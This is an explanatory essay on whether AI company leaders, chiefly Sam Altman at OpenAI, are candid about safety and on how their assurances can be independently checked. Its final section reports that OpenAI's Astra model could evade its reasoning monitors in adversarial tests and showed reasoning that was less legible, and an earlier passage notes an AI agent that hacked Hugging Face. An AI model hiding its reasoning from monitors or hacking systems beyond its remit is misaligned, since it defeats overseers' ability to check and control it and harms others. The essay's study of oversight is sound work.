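# Candour of AI company leaders and independent checking of their safety statements

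## Why the public depends on what AI companies say about safety

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded that "he was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. The announcement gave no examples. Altman returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and, according to OpenAI, found that his conduct had not required his removal.

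The directors had the power to question Altman and to dismiss him, and they still complained about what he had told them. Most people who want to know whether an AI system is safe have much less access to the facts. They cannot call a meeting or demand a file, so when an executive says that a model was tested or that a safeguard is in place, they need some other reason to believe it.

A safety assurance is a statement by an AI company or its leader that a safety practice exists, that staff followed it, or that they will follow it. Many decisions depend on such statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether promised safeguards exist but currently have few ways to find out.

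### What stays inside the company

Before a company releases a model, its staff test it, for instance to see whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The public learns the results that the company publishes. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether its result holds in ordinary use. Readers also cannot tell whether someone softened an awkward finding or left it out.

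Incidents and staffing are even harder to see. Outsiders don't know how many people worked on a test, how many days they had, or whether any of them objected. These details tend to come out by accident. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a September 2026 New York Times report, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. The newspaper reported that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. This happened months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack has since led to a class action against OpenAI. The public learned of the emails because the newspaper obtained them.

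*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release. It gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks, which Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. No customer or academic could have tested the model in that time, and few would have known it existed.

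AI companies publish a good deal about safety, including safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out which risks a company tests for and what it will do at set levels of danger. A system card is published with a model and describes its tests and safeguards. The company writes both documents, chooses the tests, sets the danger levels and decides how much detail to publish.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now gives these documents a legal basis in California. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card may include all of this. Companies do not have to publish these summaries for a model that only their own staff use. They may also redact passages to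 protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of thing they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score was about 41. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. The companies reported many test results but usually described their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the work. Only some let outsiders assess a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model trained on those questions will seem more capable than it is.

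The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed their criteria in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The index also measures disclosure, not safety. A company could be careful but secretive, and an outsider could not tell it from one that was careless and secretive.

A company's public statements about safety can leave out doubts that it records privately. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with that of a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the work was going significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and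 thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording matched the central estimate but omitted the possibility that the true figure was above two.

Outsiders know about the difference because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' risk assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low in July, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. The public still had to take METR's word for part of this. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its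 main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. Companies often have respectable reasons for secrecy. A full account of how a model might help to make a nerve agent would itself be dangerous, and a detailed description of a safeguard may help someone get round it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, so fuller publication could narrow the gap in knowledge but never close it. They also describe a conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money from releasing it, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a model early. The people who know most about a model's safety therefore have a stake in the answer, and outsiders,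 who may have no stake, know too little to judge it.

### Who can see what

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Brundage and colleagues call a model "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of ability. The California Legislature instead defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. Under either definition, the companies that matter most here are OpenAI, led by Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; Google, led by Sundar Pichai, whose AI laboratory Demis Hassabis leads; Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg; and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

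The chief executive of a large AI company will seldom have watched a safety test, even though they can in principle see everything in the company. They will know of the test from a summary relayed by several people, and can therefore give a false assurance that they sincerely believe.

A board of directors oversees the chief executive and can demand records, but it gets most of its information from management. After Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive, OpenAI's board consisted of the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, who did not see the work day to day.

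A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests models or examines a company's practices, often by agreement with the company. It sees what the agreement allows, which can be a lot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and private information on how staff used and monitored them. Any of the four could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it. METR also received material for an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

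An auditor is an outside body that compares a company's claims or practices with a stated standard and reports a conclusion, whereas an evaluator might simply measure how good a model is at hacking. What an auditor sees will depend on its contract, and most frontier developers are only now arranging such contracts. On 29 September 2026 six companies (the five above and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement in which they promise internal controls, outside audits and review by a board committee. President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The six have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, found no date by which the auditors must finish their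 work.

A regulator sees what the law requires a company to send it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment a large developer has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It also receives reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days of their discovery. These documents are exempt from the state's public records law, and the definition of an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of the numerical parameters that make up a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

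### One assurance taken apart

Suppose a chief executive says, "Our new model passed our safety review before release." Statements like this are common. It sounds like a single fact but contains at least five that a listener would need to check.

| What the sentence asserts | What would settle it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety review of this model took place | The review's report and working papers | Staff who took part; a board, evaluator or auditor with access to the papers |
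| The review covered the version that customers received | Records of any training or change to safeguards after the tests | Engineers; an outside checker with access to both versions |
| The review dealt with the dangers that matter | The list of risks and the test methods | Any expert reader, if the system card is detailed; otherwise an evaluator who can repeat the tests |
| The model passed | The full results, and a pass mark that somebody wrote down beforehand | A board or auditor; the public, if the company has published both |
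| The review ended before release | A dated approval | A board or auditor; the public knows only the release date |

The words "our" and "release" also matter. "Our" review means the company's own staff, or people it chose, did the work, and readers can't tell from the sentence whether they were free to fail the model. "Release" means release to customers, so if employees had already been using the model for six weeks, the assurance does not cover those weeks.

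Suppose the reviewers finished their tests, engineers then trained the model for another two weeks, and nobody repeated the tests. The executive may not know this, or may think it a detail, but a customer would probably want to know. Candour here means telling people what they need to know for their role without waiting for them to ask, so a speaker can fail at it by leaving something out as well as by saying something false.

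Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale. If they get it to do something dangerous, they show that a safeguard is weak now, but they do not learn whether reviewers had already found the weakness and approved the model anyway, or whether anyone reviewed it at all.

Disputes about assurances like this one tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether a particular leader's word deserves less weight than another's, which depends on what the leader told colleagues, what those colleagues needed to know, and how earlier promises turned out. The second is whether anyone's word should be enough, which depends on incentives and access to records. These would be much the same under a different chief executive. Someone might think the board treated Altman unfairly in 2023 and still want an auditor at OpenAI, or distrust Altman and still accept a rival's word.

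Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He argued that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI, and every other AI developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

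## What "not consistently candid" meant and what the evidence shows

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they called him "not consistently candid" rather than a liar. The two accusations need different evidence, because lying means saying something you believe to be false, while a person can fail to be candid without saying anything false.

### Candour, honesty, accuracy and promises

Candour means volunteering what people need to know for their role. It demands more than honesty, which only requires that speakers not try to make others believe what they themselves think is false. A statement is accurate if it matches the facts, whatever the speaker intended. Whether people keep a promise depends on what they do after making it.

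Honesty, accuracy and candour are different things. Suppose a chief executive tells the board that staff have finished testing a new model. If the head of testing misinformed the executive, the statement is honest but inaccurate. If the tests did finish, but the executive leaves out that two testers objected in writing to the release, the statement is accurate and may still be honest, but it isn't candid. If the executive sincerely promises to repeat the tests within a month but then can't find the staff, candour requires telling the board that the promise won't be kept.

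How much candour a speaker owes depends on the listener. Directors, unlike journalists and still less competitors, are entitled to hear the testers' objections, because they have to supervise the chief executive and decide whether to keep that person in the job. They can ask only about things they already know exist, so a chief executive who merely avoids lying can still leave them unaware of something they need to know.

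OpenAI's directors also had an unusually broad job. They governed a nonprofit that controlled the whole company, and OpenAI described their fundamental responsibility as advancing its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the directors, wrote after stepping down that the dismissal was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", as Fortune (2023) reported. She denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

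A chief executive cannot tell a board everything, and trying to would overwhelm the directors, so the executive has to judge what matters. Anyone who accuses an executive of withholding information therefore needs to show that the executive knew it at the time and that the directors needed it.

In May 2024 Toner said that nobody had told the board in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Altman did not deny it, but replied that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that its model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. Staff expected little from it. According to The Atlantic, some of them bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

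Toner's complaint here is that Altman left the board uninformed, not that he lied to it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay that goes through her claims one by one, argues that this would clearly be misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and finds no public evidence of one. That is a slightly too strict test of candour, which includes volunteering things nobody thought to ask for. A director of a nonprofit with a duty to the public might well have wanted an email about a chatbot that anyone could use. But ChatGPT's later success makes the omission look worse than it did at the time, and given what Altman could have known in November 2022, it was a small lapse at most.

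### The dismissal

At a video meeting on 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove Greg Brockman, the chair, from the board. The four were Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman quit the company, hundreds of employees signed a letter asking for both men back, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered jobs to Altman and the staff. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not sustain the decision, and on 21 November they agreed to rehire him. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

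In a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Within days of the vote, he signed the letter asking for Altman's return. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

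### Toner's account

The former directors gave no public examples for six months. Then, on 26 May 2024, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist. The Decoder reported that they accused Altman of working against board oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying". Two days later, the podcast The TED AI Show released a long interview with Toner. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. She gave three examples besides ChatGPT.

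Toner said, for example, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, even though he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has confirmed that the fund was in his name. It said that this was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always temporary and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. His ownership ended by April 2024.

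Altman had told a Senate hearing, "I have no equity in OpenAI". That was accurate and, if OpenAI's account of the fund is right, honest. A director deciding whether to count him as independent would still have wanted to know about the fund. So if Altman kept it from the board, he was not candid, even if he stood to gain nothing. The more serious charge, that he told the directors he had no financial interest, depends on Toner's account, and no record of those conversations has become public.

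Toner also said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said this made it "basically impossible" for the directors to know how well the processes worked. This is the gravest of her claims for anyone interested in safety assurances, but also the vaguest, because she gave no dates, named no process and produced no document.

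Her remaining example concerned a paper she published with others in October 2023, which described Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Altman had told directors that McCauley wanted Toner out, which McCauley called "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal reported, more cautiously, that Altman had left one director with a misleading impression of another's view. The directors had compared notes on their conversations with him, but nobody has published the notes.

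The allegation is that Altman misreported one director's opinion to another. If he did so knowingly, he lied, and this would have damaged the directors' ability to act together. Wanting Toner to leave was not in itself improper. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had found her article a strange thing for a director to write and had at one point supported her removal.

Altman said the day after the interview that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. Few former employees publicly supported either version at the time, though OpenAI's exit agreements had given them a financial reason to keep quiet.

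### Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony

Much of what is now public came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought in 2024 against Altman, Brockman, the company and Microsoft. The lawsuit produced the most direct evidence of the information the directors had in 2023.

Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. It opened with the claim that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever confirmed under oath that this had been his view. He sent the memo in an email that disappears after reading because he feared leaks. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions disappear. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had spent about a year gathering the evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever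 says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about the source of that evidence, and his answers weaken the memo considerably. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo repeated a story that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, because of similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. He also had not spoken to several other people named in the memo, and said that it had not occurred to him to do so. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had learned no facts that changed his mind.

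Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he regarded as lying. An outsider would need to know what Altman said to each of them, and when, before ruling out that he had changed his plans or wanted to please both.

Murati's own testimony is stronger evidence because she was describing conversations she took part in. The court saw her video deposition on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she said "No".

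Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the safety board. The memo also had a section about Altman lying to Murati over Kwon's opinion of the safety board, apparently about the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. His version therefore repeats Murati's account second-hand and adds no evidence to it.

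Her account shows that Altman's statement did not match what the company's lawyer told her. It does not show what Altman believed. He might have misunderstood Kwon or remembered an earlier conversation, in which case the statement was inaccurate but not dishonest. The board's announcement complained about his communications with the board, so this statement to an executive is not itself an example. It does bear directly on safety, because the model might not have gone through its review if Murati had believed him.

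Lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been candid, truthful and honest with her by the autumn of 2023. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she replied "Not always" and agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. Yet she described her criticism as "completely management related" and also faulted the board, saying that the dismissal had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Hayden Field of The Verge reviewed the messages and other exhibits that accompanied her testimony and judged that they mostly made her story more confusing.

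### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, a month before those hearings, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They had interviewed Altman and more than a hundred other people, and had seen the memos and private notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that they had found no smoking gun, only an accumulation of smaller episodes. Farrow said that most of their sources felt unable to rely on what Altman told them. Reporters do not choose their sources at random, so this majority cannot show how common that view is, but it is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

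Their main contribution on safety is a report that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without the approval of its joint safety board with OpenAI. McCauley learned of it when an employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a witness, the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton, as saying that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

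If Altman knew, this is a much better example of a failure of candour than the launch of ChatGPT, because a partner had bypassed a safety review and the directors were responsible for knowing whether such reviews worked. But Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper that summarised the investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. The case against Altman therefore depends on when he found out, and none of these accounts gives a date. Farrow also mentioned allegations that Altman had deceived directors and executives about the safety testing a product required, which resembles what Toner and Murati have described.

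Other episodes have little to do with safety. According to Amodei, Altman once denied that a contract with Microsoft contained a particular clause, and Amodei then read the clause aloud to him. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this. Colleagues also recalled him claiming to be a champion table tennis player, which he said was probably a joke.

People who know Altman disagree about how to explain such stories. One unnamed OpenAI director said that he was "unconstrained by truth". Mother Jones (2026) reports a milder view from Sue Yoon, a former director, who thought he was able to convince himself of his own changing sales pitches and was no "Machiavellian villain". If she is right, he would often believe the inaccurate things he said. Whether he believes them may not matter much to a director who has to act on what he says. Altman spoke to the reporters about being a people-pleaser,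 and Farrow thought he was beginning to reckon with the problems this caused.

The investigation also gave reasons to distrust gossip about Altman. Rivals had been spreading grave allegations about his private life, and many people in the industry repeated them as common knowledge. Farrow and Marantz looked into the allegations for months and found no evidence for them.

### The WilmerHale review

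After Altman's return, two new directors, the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, formed a committee to look into the dismissal. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. In March 2024 the board announced its full confidence in Altman, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings.

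Several of WilmerHale's findings favour Altman. It found that his conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to answer their concerns, although their announcement had referred to "a deliberative review process".

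Other WilmerHale findings support the former directors. The firm concluded that their announcement accurately recounted their decision and reasons, that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, and that they acted within their broad discretion.

OpenAI published only the summary, which, as Gerut (2024) observed in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, does not explain what caused the loss of trust. Farrow and Marantz reported that WilmerHale gave its findings orally and wrote no report. Altman told them he believed that every director who joined after his return had received these briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". On thezvi's reading of their article, the inquiry looked narrowly for criminal conduct, but the published summary describes a comprehensive review that covered management and governance. Sutskever, whom the lawyers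 interviewed, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

The phrase "did not mandate removal" is weaker than it sounds. It means WilmerHale found that nothing Altman had done obliged the directors to dismiss him, and WilmerHale also found that they were free to do so. Much conduct, possibly including some lack of candour, could permit dismissal without requiring it. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the board, although a finding that he had not would have been the obvious way to clear him.

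Taylor and Summers went further in their own names when they replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they did not accept the pair's claims about events at OpenAI, and that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They also said they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact.

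Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objects that the two were rebutting a claim the former board had never made. The board had complained about candour and said nothing of an immediate danger. He is right about the wording. Toner had herself denied in 2023 that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down, which matches WilmerHale's finding on the pace of development. Most of the review explains why the directors acted and whether they had to. Whether Altman told them the truth on particular occasions remains unresolved.

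If Altman repeatedly misinformed the board about safety processes, as Toner claims, one might expect WilmerHale's review to have found that safety played some part in the decision to dismiss him. Her claim and the review can both be right, because a director may have no particular worry about a product and still find it intolerable not to know whether anyone has checked it. But the review's finding makes it harder to argue that false statements about safety were the main cause of the dismissal.

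The new directors' confidence in Altman is also some evidence in his favour. A chief executive owes directors candour, and Taylor and Summers were speaking from their own experience as directors. Keeping him would have been a considerable risk if WilmerHale had found flagrant lies. But the two directors were describing a later period, when Altman knew they were examining his conduct, and they had just watched OpenAI nearly collapse without him.

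### The witnesses and the trial

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion to the nonprofit. He owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a rival. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Jurors therefore heard that testimony in the form that suited Musk.

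The witnesses had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, which gave him good reason not to damage it. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats because of the decision they were defending. After the dismissal, the board also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive director. None of this makes their evidence false. Murati also criticised Musk, recalling him "creating chaos" among executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

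Altman, who had the largest stake of all, testified on 12 May 2026 and rejected the testimony that had portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jurors had also heard Toner, in video testimony, attribute his dismissal to a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause".

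On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims after about two hours. They found that he had sued after the three-year limit had run out and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk vowed to appeal. The result doesn't establish whether the accusations about Altman's candour are true. A ruling on the merits might not have done so either, since Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

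### How well each claim is supported

Murati's is the only safety allegation that is sworn, first-hand and about a particular statement. The table lists the claims roughly from best supported to weakest.

| Claim | Public evidence | Reply, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The Startup Fund was in Altman's name | Documented: OpenAI confirmed it | OpenAI denies that he had a financial interest; no record shows what he told the board |
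| The board was not told in advance of ChatGPT's launch | Toner's public statement, which Altman did not deny | He considered it a minor research release |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | Sworn, from a participant | Altman denies being dishonest; he may have misunderstood the lawyer |
| Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Sworn as Sutskever's opinion; Toner also testified to a pattern | Much of the memo was second-hand; Altman rejects the description |
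| Altman gave directors inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner's interview; similar allegations in The New Yorker | No dates or documents; Altman disputes her recollection |
| Altman did not tell the board about the GPT-4 test in India | The New Yorker, with one named former researcher | Nobody has established when he learned of it |
| Altman misreported McCauley's view in order to remove Toner | Toner's interview; details from unnamed sources | Altman disputes her recollection; the directors' notes are unpublished |
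| WilmerHale cleared Altman of misleading the board | None: the published summary has no finding either way | Taylor and Summers reject the former directors' claims |

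## Which safety statements can be checked, and how earlier ones held up

Many of the accusations against Altman concern private conversations, and people still disagree about what he said in them. Public statements are easier to check because their wording is on record, though how much easier depends on the kind of statement.

On 23 September 2026, Altman addressed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. He said OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past", which is a report of practice, and promised that it would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, which is a statement of value. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), forecast in *An Alien Mind* that the AI systems of the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as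 large as those so far.

| Kind of statement | What would make it false | Who could find out | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of present or past practice | The practice did not exist at the time, or staff did not follow it | Staff who did the work; a board, evaluator or auditor | Dated records, and interviews with those staff |
| Promise | The deadline or triggering event passes and the company has not acted | Anyone, if the company promised to publish something; otherwise insiders and outside checkers | None for a publication; internal records for anything else |
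| Forecast | The event does not happen in the stated time (one outcome cannot refute a forecast of, say, 70%) | Anyone who waits | None to judge accuracy; private forecasts from the same date to judge sincerity |
| Declaration of values | No single event, though a run of contrary decisions would show that the speaker does not hold the value | People who see what the company does when safety costs it time or money | Budgets, minutes and release decisions |

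Altman's claim about the past has some public support. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently paused training. But the pauses came after the companies' AI agents had gone wrong in the real world. OpenAI's had hacked Hugging Face. "Unilaterally" may well be fair if it means that OpenAI had no agreement with rivals to pause, but a diplomat who took it to mean that OpenAI had slowed down before anything went wrong would have been mistaken.

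### Broken promises and misleading truths

A promise is sincere if the speaker intends to keep it when making it. Whether the company then keeps it also depends on factors such as money, rivals, and who controls the resources, so a broken promise is only weak evidence that the speaker was insincere. Evidence from the time of the promise, such as a budget that left no money for it, is stronger.

A true statement can also mislead, as when a company reports a test without saying that it trained the model further before release. Even long reports can leave out such facts. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

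Some statements are easy to confirm but not very informative. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Pachocki tells reporters that OpenAI has been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards". Any of those organisations could confirm the talks, but his statement would be true even if the talks never produced a standard.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

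In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, though the South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledge would equal 2% of the new total, or 0.5% a year if spread evenly over four years.

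OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Six people familiar with its work said that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had routinely refused its requests for more computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth. People close to a team that has lost an argument about resources may exaggerate, but Leike said under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

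OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. That summer it told a group of US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The 2023 announcement partly supports this account of the commitment's scope, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent AI and described the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate work, so counting that work towards the 20% would broaden the original promise.

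The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the pledge as written. Checking this would require the July 2023 compute total, a record of the chip time each project has had since, and a rule for which projects count. The team's supporters still had good reason to feel let down. When OpenAI made the pledge, Leike remarked that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). None of this shows that OpenAI's leaders were insincere in 2023, but if they really had no method of calculation, they had probably not worked out how to keep their promise.

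### The remarks before Astra's release

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Companies monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used a design called recurrent depth. A model with this design passes data through the same part of its network several times without writing anything down, so it needs less computing power, but some of its reasoning doesn't appear in the chain of thought.

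Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied on X that "we care deeply" about monitoring chains of thought, and that OpenAI had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited use of the design to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also thought monitoring might become harder, but for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

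OpenAI released Astra about two days later, along with some unflattering test results. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where it was instructed to try. Overall, it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour and was more often empty or nearly empty. The Stack reports that OpenAI was confident the new design had not caused this.

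Critics have treated the release of Astra as a contradiction of Pachocki's words. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) quotes him as wanting "to prevent a race into unmonitorability" but omits the rest of the sentence, "kicked off by confused reporting", which appears in TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Pachocki was complaining that press coverage might push other companies into a race. The shortened quotation sounds like a general pledge to keep AI monitorable, which the release would then seem to break.

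What he did say holds up fairly well. "We care deeply" states a value, and releasing one model that is harder to monitor does not disprove it. His claim that OpenAI had worked to preserve monitoring describes what the company did, and it can be true even though monitoring became harder. In 2025 he and about forty other researchers published a paper asking developers to report how monitorable their models were, and OpenAI did so for Astra even though the results were bad. The claim about the cause is harder to check, because an outsider would need OpenAI's experiments comparing the new design with the old one.

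His remarks were less candid about timing. He wrote that monitoring *could* become harder, but OpenAI probably already knew that it had. The omission mattered to anyone following the argument that week, though the company corrected it about two days later by publishing its results.

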